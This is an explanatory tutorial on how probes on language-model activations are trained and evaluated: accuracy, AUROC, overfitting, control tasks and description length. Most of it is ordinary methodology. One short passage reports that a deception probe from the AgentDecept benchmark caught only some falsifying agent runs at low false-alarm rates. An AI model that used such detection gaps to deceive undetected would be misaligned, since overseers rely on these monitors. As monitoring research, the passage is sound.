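# Probe accuracy during training and on out-of-distribution data

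## How a probe is trained and tested

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a neural network's input or output from the numbers inside the network. A language model splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of a few thousand numbers, called an activation, for each token. To find out whether activations differ between true and false sentences, a researcher collects activations for sentences known to be true or false and trains a probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe then classifies new sentences correctly, the activations contained information about truth, or at least about something that correlated with truth in those sentences.

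The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of image networks, with the image's class as the label. The paper compared the probes to thermometers placed at many locations. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block of layers. The error fell steadily through the middle layers, even though training directly pushed only the final layer to make the classes easy to separate.

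Later work applied probes to language models. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used them to test whether language models represent the truth of factual statements along a single direction. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes at Google DeepMind that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings went into monitors that now run on Google's Gemini models. Such probes are attractive mainly because they cost little to run. Having a second, comparable language model read every conversation can double the bill, whereas a probe adds only a little arithmetic to activations the monitored model already computes. Researchers also add a probe's direction to the activations to steer a model's behaviour. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026)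 compares this use with detection.

### A running example

Suppose a researcher has 3,000 short statements, half of them true, like those Marks and Tegmark made from templates. One of their true statements is "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", and a false one in the same form puts Baghdad in China. The researcher runs a language model on each statement and saves the activation at one middle layer, at the final full stop. Marks and Tegmark chose that position because, when they swapped activations between pairs of runs, the ones there affected whether the model called the statement true. Each activation has 5,120 numbers, as in LLaMA-2-13B, one of the models they studied. The data form a table of 3,000 rows and 5,120 columns, with a label for each row. The researcher randomly splits the statements 80/20, with 2,400 for training and 600 for testing.

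The researcher normally freezes the network, so training changes only the probe. A linear probe here has 5,121 adjustable numbers. Freezing also means the network has to process each statement only once. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, but could read saved features for about 6,000 a second from disk. Many passes over the same small dataset therefore take little time, which is partly why people run so many.

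### The score, the loss and the gradient step

A linear probe gives an activation x the score

s = w·x + b

where w holds one weight for each of the 5,120 numbers, w·x is the sum of the products, and b is a single offset. The probe direction is w scaled to length one. The logistic function turns the score into a probability that the statement is true, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of zero means 0.5. With y = 1 for a true statement and y = 0 for a false one, the logistic loss on one example is

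L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A true statement with p = 0.9 costs 0.11, and one with p = 0.2 costs 1.61. Training lowers the average of these costs by small steps against the gradient, which for this loss has a very simple form: (p − y)x for the weights and p − y for the offset. One step over n examples, with a step size η, is

w ← w − η · (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

b ← b − η · (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

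Training moves w towards the activation of each true statement and away from the activation of each false one, weighting each statement by the probe's error on it. The true statement at p = 0.2 has an error of 0.8, so it gets eight times the weight of the one at p = 0.9, which has an error of 0.1.

If w and b start at zero, every p is 0.5, and with equal numbers of true and false statements the first training step moves w in the direction from the mean false activation to the mean true one. Marks and Tegmark's "mass-mean" probe uses this difference of means as its direction, without any optimisation. Logistic regression keeps updating w, and the statements it still gets wrong or only narrowly gets right have a growing share of the influence on each update. Alain and Bengio point out that the problem is convex, so the probe can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum, but its direction may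 take a very long time to settle if the data can be separated perfectly.

Two other probe designs are common in the literature. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe puts one or more nonlinear layers between the activation and the score, so its decision boundary can be curved. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes one such probe, Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 classifier of true and false statements. An attention probe takes the activations of many tokens and learns how much weight to give each, instead of using the last token or a plain average. Training either probe is a non-convex problem, so the result can depend on the initial parameters.

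A batch is the group of examples used in one gradient step, and an epoch is one pass over the whole training set. With batches of 100, the 2,400 training statements make 24 steps per epoch. Because the number of steps in an epoch depends on the batch size, epoch counts are hard to compare between studies. Kramár and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs but put the entire training set into every batch, so their run took 1,000 steps. A run with 24 steps per epoch passes that total in its 42nd epoch. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Bajwa and Poesio trained their attention probe from three seeds and averaged the scores.

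### Validation, accuracy and AUROC

The 600 test statements are for the final score. Choosing the best layer, checkpoint or seed requires separate held-out data, called a validation set, because a probe picked for doing well on certain examples will tend to look better on those examples than on others. The researcher could take the validation set from the 2,400 or split the 600. If there is nothing to choose, all 600 stay in the test set.

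Accuracy is the share of statements that the probe classifies correctly. It depends on the decision threshold, the score above which the probe classifies a statement as "true". The usual threshold for logistic regression is zero. If the probe classifies 540 of the 600 test statements correctly at that threshold, its accuracy is 90%.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. The 600 statements include about 300 true and 300 false ones, which form about 90,000 pairs of one true and one false statement. AUROC is the fraction of those pairs in which the true statement has the higher score. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means a completely reversed ranking. Adding the same large number to every score leaves the ranking and AUROC unchanged, but it puts every statement above zero, so accuracy drops to about 50%. Bajwa and Poesio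 preferred AUROC for a similar reason, since no single threshold suits different kinds of probe or carries over safely from one dataset to another.

Using a probe as an alarm requires setting a threshold, and a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when the threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, includes a linear probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns raised a false alarm, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 18.9%.

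### In-distribution and out-of-distribution data

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out examples from the same source as the training examples (here, the 600 examples). Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on examples from a different source, topic, format or task. Marks and Tegmark measured each probe's ID accuracy on the 20% of its dataset not used for training, and its OOD accuracy on every other dataset in full.

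Test data can differ from the training data to varying degrees. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) built a series of test sets that starts with plain city facts and adds negation, conjunction and counting. They built a separate series for arithmetic. The table orders some of their statements, and some from Marks and Tegmark, roughly by how much they differ from the 2,400 city statements used to train a probe.

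| Test statements | What has changed since training |
|---|---|
| The 600 held-out statements | Only the individual statement |
| Same template, cities absent from training | The names |
| "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | The word "not", which reverses what makes the sentence true |
| Two city facts joined by "and" | Sentence structure, and two facts to check |
| "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | A count over several facts |
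| "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." | The subject |
| "37 + 15 = 52." | The task, which is now calculation |

The line between ID and OOD is partly a convention. New cities in the old template count as in-distribution for most purposes. But if the dataset has one true and one false statement about each city, a random split will usually leave a test statement's partner in the training set. A split by city won't, so its test data is a little further from the training data. The order at the other end of the table is debatable, and Poulis and colleagues call their own ranking intuitive rather than strict. Test data can also differ in more than subject matter. For example, Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts and tested on very long ones. Bajwa and Poesio tested a probe for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) on arithmetic claims laid out exactly like its training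 examples. They also trained a probe for high-stakes situations on synthetic single messages and tested it on real conversations, which is a much larger change, though both tests are called OOD.

How different a test set looks from the training data is also a poor guide to how well a probe will do on it. In the larger models that Marks and Tegmark studied, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words. Yet Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on plain sentences about cities can rank the negated versions of those sentences backwards at some layers. Such uneven results are to be expected if, as Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the activations contain some directions that track truth across many kinds of statement and others that track it for only one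 kind. An OOD accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test set was used.

### Linear separability and the counting rule

Labelled points are linearly separable if some flat boundary puts all the points with one label on one side and the rest on the other. The boundary is the set of points x where w·x + b = 0, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a flat surface of 5,119 dimensions in 5,120.

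In d dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to d + 1 points by label, however the two labels are assigned, provided the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. In two dimensions, for example, a line can separate the corners of a triangle under any labelling, but it cannot separate one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair.

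In the running example, requiring a score of +1 on every statement labelled true and −1 on every statement labelled false gives 2,400 linear equations in 5,121 unknowns. General position makes the equations independent, so they have a solution for any pattern of +1s and −1s. The researcher could replace the real labels with coin tosses and still obtain a linear probe that is right on all 2,400 training statements.

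Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 what happens beyond the limit, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Take p points and boundaries through the origin in N dimensions, and let C(p, N) be the number of labellings that some boundary separates. Add one more point. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new one in at least one way, and in two ways if a separating boundary can pass through the new point, since a tiny tilt then puts that point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so

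C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

and, working down to a single point,

C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

An offset b acts like one extra coordinate that always equals 1, so a probe on d numbers has N = d + 1. Four points in the plane have 16 possible labellings, of which 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 are separable. If the points form a square, the two exceptions are the labellings that put each pair of opposite corners in its own class. With 5,120 numbers per activation, all labellings are separable up to 5,121 points, and half are separable at 10,242 points. The 2,400 training statements are far too few to constrain the probe.

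Published probes often have fewer training examples than dimensions. The main probe in *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of whether language models represent upcoming choices, has 2,625 training examples in 5,376 dimensions, and the paper discusses overfitting among its limitations. Ying and colleagues had about 1,200 statements for most of the kinds of truth they studied, in 8,192 dimensions. Alain and Bengio warned early on that a probe with too many features could fit anything, even random labels, which would make its measurements meaningless. They reduced the number of features before probing large networks.

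The rule has a condition that real activations can come close to violating. No probe can fit two statements with identical activations and opposite labels. More commonly, activations vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest. Ying and colleagues put the effective dimensionality of their data below 100. The remaining directions usually still contain some variation, so a perfect fit to random labels probably exists. But that fit needs large weights on those directions, and gradient descent takes many steps to build them up, so a probe may not have reached it after 50 epochs.

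A perfect score on the 2,400 training statements is no evidence that the activations encode truth. The 600 held-out statements are a better check, because a probe trained on random labels would classify only about half of those statements correctly.

Suppose the researcher saves a checkpoint after every epoch and plots accuracy on the training statements, the 600 held-out statements and a set of negated sentences. Training accuracy climbs towards 100%, as the counting rule allows. Held-out accuracy rises and then wobbles by a point or two, while accuracy on the negated sentences may swing much more widely. Why do the curves move when the network is frozen and the data stay the same? What can we learn about the probe and the network from accuracy on each set? Once the probe classifies every training statement correctly, what can further epochs add?

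## What in-distribution accuracy shows

### Sampling error

A probe that classifies 90% of its held-out statements correctly would score a little more or less on another set of statements from the same source. If the probe's true accuracy over the whole source is p, and the n test examples are independent of each other, the typical size of this chance deviation is the standard error

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

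For an accuracy of 90% on 200 examples, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/200) = 0.021, or 2.1 points. The true accuracy lies within two standard errors of the measured one in about 95% of such tests, so a score of 90% on 200 examples is consistent with true accuracies from about 86% to 94%. With the 600 held-out statements of the running example, the standard error falls to 1.2 points. Halving that would take 2,400 statements.

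The formula fails for a perfect score because it gives an error of zero. Kohavi (1995) avoids this in *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection* by solving a quadratic equation for the true accuracy. With this method, 200 correct answers out of 200 are still consistent with a true accuracy as low as 98.1%.

Comparing two checkpoints of one probe calls for a different calculation, because both classify the same statements and an easy test set helps both. Suppose an extra epoch raises accuracy on 200 examples from 90% to 92%. One way this can happen is that the probe corrects 12 of its old mistakes and makes 8 new ones. The other 180 examples don't help to decide which checkpoint is better, since both got them right or both got them wrong. If the checkpoints were equally good, each of the 20 changed answers would be as likely to be a gain as a loss.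 McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

(12 − 8)² / (12 + 8) = 0.8

The statistic has to pass 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and 0.8 is far below that. Twenty tosses of a fair coin split 12–8 or more unevenly about half the time. To be significant, 20 changed answers would have to split at least 15–5, a rise of at least 5 points. The two accuracies are not enough to run the test, so the researcher has to save the individual answers at each checkpoint.

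This assumes that the examples are independent, but statements about the same entity usually aren't. Suppose the 200 test statements consist of four about each of 50 cities. If the language model has learned nothing about a city, the probe may get all four of its statements wrong. The standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of statements per city and ρ is the correlation between the probe being right on one statement about a city and being right on another. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the 200 statements give the same precision as 80 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 2.1 to 3.4 points. The correlation can also be negative. For example, a probe that calls every statement about Sevastopol true gets exactly one right in each true–false pair, so its score varies less than it would if the statements were independent. Resampling whole cities instead of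 single statements handles both cases and doesn't require an estimate of ρ.

Templates are a harder problem. All 600 held-out statements in the running example have the form "The city of X is in Y". They may give a good estimate of accuracy on sentences of that form, but they cover only one way of stating a fact, and adding more cities doesn't change that.

### Do lucky seeds carry over to new data?

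Two runs that differ only in their seed usually end with different test scores. The largest study of whether the higher-scoring run is really better used whole image networks rather than probes. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes with 10,000 test images. Jordan did 60,000 runs at each of four training lengths (0, 4, 16 and 64 epochs).

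After 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points between runs and a gap of 1.4 points between the best run and the worst. Some seeds passed 95%, making over 10% fewer errors than average. Jordan split the test images into two halves of 5,000 and scored every run on both. After short training, runs that did well on one half tended to do well on the other, but after 64 epochs this relationship had almost disappeared. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was not above average on the second.

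After long training, a run's errors on different images are close to independent. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. If εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong, independent errors on n test images would give the test accuracy a variance of (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) between runs. Jordan showed that the observed variance minus this quantity, multiplied by n/(n − 1), is an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy between runs. After 64 epochs, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points and the predicted one was 0.145, so the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was only 0.033 points. After 4 epochs, the standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.52 points, so some of the briefly trained networks really were better than others.

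The standard error of a test accuracy includes chance variation in which images ended up in the test set. The spread between seeds leaves this out when every run is tested on the same images, as Jordan's were. That spread was 0.15 points, while the standard error at 94.4% on 10,000 images is 0.23 points. Close agreement between seeds therefore doesn't show that a test set is large enough. Regularised linear probes are an extreme case, because training them is a convex problem with a single best solution. When Jordan repeatedly trained a regularised linear model on CIFAR-10, its accuracy varied by less than 0.01 points. Five seeds of a regularised logistic-regression probe, trained to the end, could agree almost perfectly on 200 examples and all differ from the true accuracy by 2 points.

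A seed that does better on the test set sometimes does better on new data too. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a language network, 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. For the smaller size, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points, compared with 0.80 on the test set. For the larger size, it was 2.08 compared with 2.24, so nearly all of the variation reflected real differences between runs. The larger network's fine-tuning was unstable, and some runs went badly. A researcher would have to measure whether MLP and attention probes behave more like the stable networks or the unstable one.

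Accuracy also varied more between training runs when the test images differed in kind from the training images. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and estimated the spread of true accuracy on several test sets. It was 0.034 points on the standard one and 0.071 on ImageNet-V2, which its makers built to match the original. On two shifted sets, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, it was about 0.18 points, and on ImageNet-Sketch it was 0.257. With that spread, an average group of 50 runs contains two networks that differ by more than a point in true accuracy on sketches, although they are practically equal on photographs. Doing well on one shifted set did not generally predict doing well on the others. The strongest correlation was between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain sketch-like pictures, and its R² was only 0.14. Jordan did not know why the differences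 between networks are larger on shifted data.

### When a random split leaves training and test data dependent

Test examples also have to be independent of the training examples. A random split of a fixed dataset doesn't quite achieve this, because whatever goes into one part is missing from the other. Kohavi demonstrated the problem with a dataset of 150 irises, 50 from each of three species, and a rule that always predicts the most common species in the training data. Its accuracy should be 33.3%. Leave-one-out testing trains on all the examples but one, tests on that one, and repeats this for every example. Removing an iris leaves 49 of its species and 50 of each other species, so the rule is always wrong and scores 0%. All 150 tests give the same result, so the estimate looks perfectly stable. With random splits into two thirds for training and one third for testing, the rule averaged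 21.68%.

The same rule would score 0% under leave-one-out testing on 1,500 true and 1,500 false statements. With an 80/20 split it would score about 48.5%, so an overall label imbalance lowers the score only slightly at this size. Stratified splits, which keep the proportion of each label the same in both parts, remove this imbalance. But a dataset of statements contains many small groups, such as all the statements about one country, and stratifying by label doesn't balance those.

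One example comes from a forum exchange about XOR features. The XOR of two features is present when exactly one of them is, for instance when a statement is either true or negated but not both. One participant had trained linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B with 1,500 statements about cities and 1,500 negated ones, using 80% of each for training. As a control, the participant shuffled the model's weights, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained the probes again. Some of the retrained probes scored below 50%. Another participant found this odd, since a probe with no useful information should do no worse than guessing.

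The researchers settled on the following explanation for test scores far below 50%. Suppose the dataset has ten statements about India, five true and five false. If the random split puts all five true ones and three false ones in the training set, the two left for testing are both false. A probe that has learned to associate India with truth then gets both wrong. With more weights than training statements, a probe can learn a separate rule of this kind for every country, and each rule is wrong more often than right on the test set. As a check, the researchers reran the experiment with 10,000 generated texts, and scores far below 50% did not recur.

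One suggestion in the exchange was to draw the training and test sets separately from the full data, with replacement. This makes the sets independent, but some statements will appear in both. If the researcher draws 500 training statements from 1,500, the probe will already have seen about 28% of the test draws. Keeping all the statements about a country on the same side of the split avoids both problems.

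Dependence between examples can raise accuracy as well as lower it. If a dataset contains several paraphrases of each statement, a random split puts some in training and others in testing, all with the same label, so a probe can score well by memorising statements. Memorising also directly raises the estimates that some methods produce. The .632 bootstrap weights accuracy on left-out examples by 0.632 and accuracy on training examples by 0.368. Kohavi calculates that a classifier that memorises its training set would get an estimate of 0.632 × 50% + 0.368 × 100% = 68.4% when the labels are coin tosses. A linear probe with more dimensions than examples can memorise its training set in this way.

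### What follows from a high score

If the split is clean, the test set is large and the probe scores 95%, then the activations for this kind of data contain information that this kind of probe can use to predict the label. This is a narrower finding than "the model represents truth".

High in-distribution accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Activations contain a lot of information that never affects the output, and a probe trained only to predict labels can't distinguish it from information that does. Testing whether the network uses the information requires an intervention, such as changing the activation along the probe direction and checking whether the network's answers change.

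In-distribution accuracy also doesn't show whether the probe detects truth or something correlated with it. True sentences about cities tend to be sentences to which a language model assigns high probability, because people write "Paris is in France" far more often than "Paris is in Japan". A probe that detects probability could score as well on these data as one that detects truth. Testing on more held-out statements from the same source would shrink the standard error but wouldn't reveal which one the probe detects, because probability and truth are correlated in those statements too.

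The result can also depend on the type of probe, as experiments with the board game Othello show. Researchers trained a network to predict legal moves and then tried to read the state of the board from its activations. Nonlinear probes could tell whether each square held a black piece, a white piece or none, but linear probes could not. Linear probes later succeeded with labels that marked each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the network apparently encoded the board in those terms. A nonlinear probe could work out a piece's colour by combining whose piece it was with whose turn it was, so the colour was partly computed by the probe rather than read directly from the activations.

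### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a score the probe could have produced by itself. They worked with part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word with one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "cat" might be tagged as an adverb wherever it appeared. Training on ordinary text would not lead a language model to encode these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word from its activation and memorising its tag. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the underlying concern that a probe can memorise that "walk" is a verb without using the word's role in the sentence.

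A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on random ones. Hewitt and Liang measured selectivity for probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model with a word-embedding layer and two layers that take context into account. They also tested probes on an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's word embeddings. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Activations | Linear probe, real tags | Linear probe, random tags | MLP probe, real tags | MLP probe, random tags |
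|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first context layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 97.3 | 92.8 |
| ELMo, second context layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 97.0 | 88.2 |
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 97.1 | 95.5 |

On the first context layer, the MLP probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's accuracy. Reducing the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut its accuracy on random tags to 80.6% and barely lowered its accuracy on real ones. Dropout, the usual method of restraining a probe, did not help. Hewitt and Liang also varied the training limit from 1,500 to 100,000 gradient steps, but stopping earlier made little difference to selectivity on tags.

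The random labels have to follow a pattern that carries over to the test set. If each of the 3,000 city statements were labeled at random independently, every probe would score about 50% on held-out statements and the control would be uninformative. A control for the running example could instead assign each city one random label, use it for all statements about that city, and measure how well a probe recovers the label on new statements about the same cities.

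The best choice of control labels depends on the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would produce the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gave all activations from the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't account for their scores.

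In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected to control tasks on two grounds. They asked why a probe should lose credit for memorising, since knowing a language is partly a matter of remembering words. They also pointed out that the control task is unlike language. Real words can be ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb), but the control task gives each word a single tag, so a lookup table is the best possible solution. Whether memorising should count against a probe depends on what the probe is for. Someone who wants the most accurate tagger has no reason to care about selectivity, but someone who wants to learn about the network does, because a tag that the probe memorised didn't come from the network.

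In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting a language model scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random tags comes from the probe alone. That assumption is too simple, because words are easier to recognise from some activations than from others. In the table above, the same linear probe scores 65.2% on one layer and 75.7% on another. Hewitt and Liang accept that both the probe and the activations contribute, and compare probes to craftspeople, whose work depends on their materials as well as their skill. Selectivity is therefore a fair way to compare two probes on the same activations, but it is harder to interpret across different networks or methods.

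High selectivity also doesn't establish that a probe reads the intended property, because a control task excludes only the shortcut that it imitates. For example, a probe that reads sentence likelihood would do well on true and false statements about cities and badly on random labels for cities, so it would be highly selective without reading truth. People sometimes claim that selectivity shows more than this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property.

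### Description length

Pimentel and colleagues objected more fundamentally to the search for simple probes. In information theory, the information that activations R carry about a label T is the uncertainty about T minus the uncertainty that remains once R is known, I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R). Any probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter one, so by this measure the most accurate probe is always best, however complicated it is.

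The same theory implies that if a network gives every sentence a different set of activations, those activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence did, because the sentence can in principle be recovered from them. This holds whether or not the network has been trained. The argument also applies to truth, since any given sentence about Sevastopol has a fixed truth value. In this sense, even a network with random weights "contains" the truth of every statement it processes. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the useful question is how easy the information is to extract, and they left it to others to define ease.

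*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offers a definition. Suppose two people both have the activations. One of them, the sender, also has the labels and wants to transmit them to the other in as few bits as possible. If the probe gives a label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is the logistic loss in different units. Labels that the probe predicts well therefore take few bits. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to communicate it.

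Their "online" code handles this by sending the labels in blocks. The first block goes at full price, one bit for each true-or-false label. Both people then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With made-up but plausible costs, the 2,400 training labels of the running example might go like this:

| Labels sent | Labels the probe has trained on | Bits per label | Total bits |
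|---|---|---|---|
| First 150 | 0 | 1.00 | 150 |
| Next 150 | 150 | 0.60 | 90 |
| Next 300 | 300 | 0.40 | 120 |
| Next 600 | 600 | 0.25 | 150 |
| Last 1,200 | 1,200 | 0.15 | 180 |

The sum is 690 bits instead of 2,400. A probe that needed 1,200 examples before it predicted well would produce a much longer code, even if it ended with the same accuracy. Labels assigned by coin toss would take at least 2,400 bits to encode on average, and more if the probe made confident guesses. Voita and Titov also used a "variational" code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and lets training prune unneeded units.

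Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with a two-layer MLP probe. On ELMo's word embeddings, which contain no context, the probe scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones, so selectivity (the first accuracy minus the second) was negative. The online code took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. On the first context layer, it took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on the word embeddings was higher for the random tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

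Description length was also steadier than accuracy between seeds. With one seed, the probe scored 97.48% on the first context layer and 97.31% on the second. With another, the order reversed, and the scores were 97.38% and 97.48%. These differences are not far above sampling error, since each score would have a standard error of about 0.07 points even if all 56,684 test words were independent. The code lengths for the two layers differed clearly with all five seeds that Voita and Titov tried.

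A code length depends on the size of the dataset, the type of probe and the division into blocks, so a figure in kilobits means little unless it is compared with others obtained under the same conditions. The variational and online codes agreed closely here, but Voita and Titov note that earlier work on image networks had found the variational code far worse than the online one. A spurious feature that is easy to read also gives a short code, just as a genuine one does. Description length measures how easily a probe can read information, but doesn't show whether the network uses that information or whether it is the right information.

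### Text-only and untrained-network baselines

A text-only baseline is a classifier that predicts the label from the words, without the network's activations. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the network computed anything beyond what the baseline does. In the running example, a classifier that adds up a weight for each word can't check whether a city and a country match. But if one country appears mostly in true statements, both the classifier and a probe can use that to predict the label.

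Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's activations in eleven languages with those of fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. Uncertainty about an English word's part of speech was 3.61 bits without either representation, 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 bits with BERT. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, which should be impossible, since BERT's activations contain both the word's identity and its context. The probe probably had too little training data to learn to extract all of that information. On grammatical relations between words, where context matters more, BERT did better than fastText in every language, but by at most 12%.

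The Turkish result shows that activations may contain the information even when a probe only matches a text-only baseline or does worse. Beating the baseline is not conclusive either, because a simple baseline detects only simple cues. A stronger baseline, such as a separate language model trained on the same labels, detects more, but it may solve the task on its own, so its success is little evidence of how the probed network represents anything.

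An untrained-network baseline keeps the network's design but replaces its learned weights with random ones. Voita and Titov randomized ELMo's two context layers, kept its trained word embeddings, and tested probes on seven language tasks. Probes on the random layers did surprisingly well, scoring 95.7% on part-of-speech tags, against 97.8% for the trained first layer, and 90.3% against 94.0% on grammatical relations. Random layers still mix each word with its neighbours, and a trained probe can use the mixture. Description lengths differed more. The online code for part-of-speech tags took 192 kilobits with the trained first layer and 294 with a random one. For phrase types such as "noun phrase", it took 570 and 1,081 kilobits.

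A probe can reach similar accuracy on a trained layer and an untrained one for different reasons. In Hewitt and Liang's table, the linear probe scores 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on the untrained network. The results with random tags show that words are much harder to recognise from the second layer, so a probe there has to get more of its accuracy from something other than word identity. The similar scores therefore don't show that the second layer learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Description length doesn't always settle such cases. In Voita and Titov's results for coreference, the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the online code is shorter for the trained second layer (55 kilobits against 65), but the variational code is shorter for the random one (54.3 against 56.8).

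## Why accuracy changes between training steps and between seeds

If the test statements stay the same, a probe's score changes only when some of its answers change. Whether the change would carry over to new statements depends on sampling error, discussed above. Within a run, each gradient step uses one batch of training statements instead of all 2,400, so the weights keep fluctuating. Runs with different seeds start from different weights and use the statements in a different order. A different sample of 2,400 training statements would also produce a different probe, even if nothing else in training were random.

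A probe's accuracy should not change if the data and the seed are both fixed. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 864 probes on activations from three language models, then repeated all the training with the same seed and got identical accuracy in all 7,776 evaluations. Published figures for variation between seeds sometimes include variation between data samples. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), the same seed sets the initial weights and the split into training and test data, so changing the seed changes both.

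### Step noise within a run

Consider a single weight w with a best value w*. Near w*, the average loss is roughly a parabola with curvature λ, so the average gradient is λ(w − w*). The gradient from one example differs from this average by a random amount with variance s². Averaging over a batch of B examples reduces the variance to s²/B. If e is the error w − w* and ξ is the batch's random deviation, one step of size η gives

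e_new = (1 − ηλ)e − ηξ

The step multiplies the old error by 1 − ηλ and adds fresh noise with variance η²s²/B. The variance of the error, V, stops changing when these two effects balance:

V = (1 − ηλ)²V + η²s²/B

Since 1 − (1 − ηλ)² equals ηλ(2 − ηλ), the long-run variance is

V = ηs² / (Bλ(2 − ηλ))

*Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) proves the same result, with σ² in place of s²/B.

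Suppose λ = s² = 1 and the batch size B is 10. With a step size of 0.1, the weight's variance V around its best value is 0.1/(10 × 1.9) = 0.0053, which gives a standard deviation of 0.073. With a step size of 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.022. Making the step size ten times smaller therefore cuts the standard deviation by a factor of about three, as does making the batch ten times larger.

Setting λ equal to s² is reasonable for logistic loss. If the probe's probabilities are correct, an example with value x in this coordinate contributes p(1 − p)x² on average to both the curvature and the gradient variance. The two then cancel, so V is close to η/(2B) for every weight when ηλ is small.

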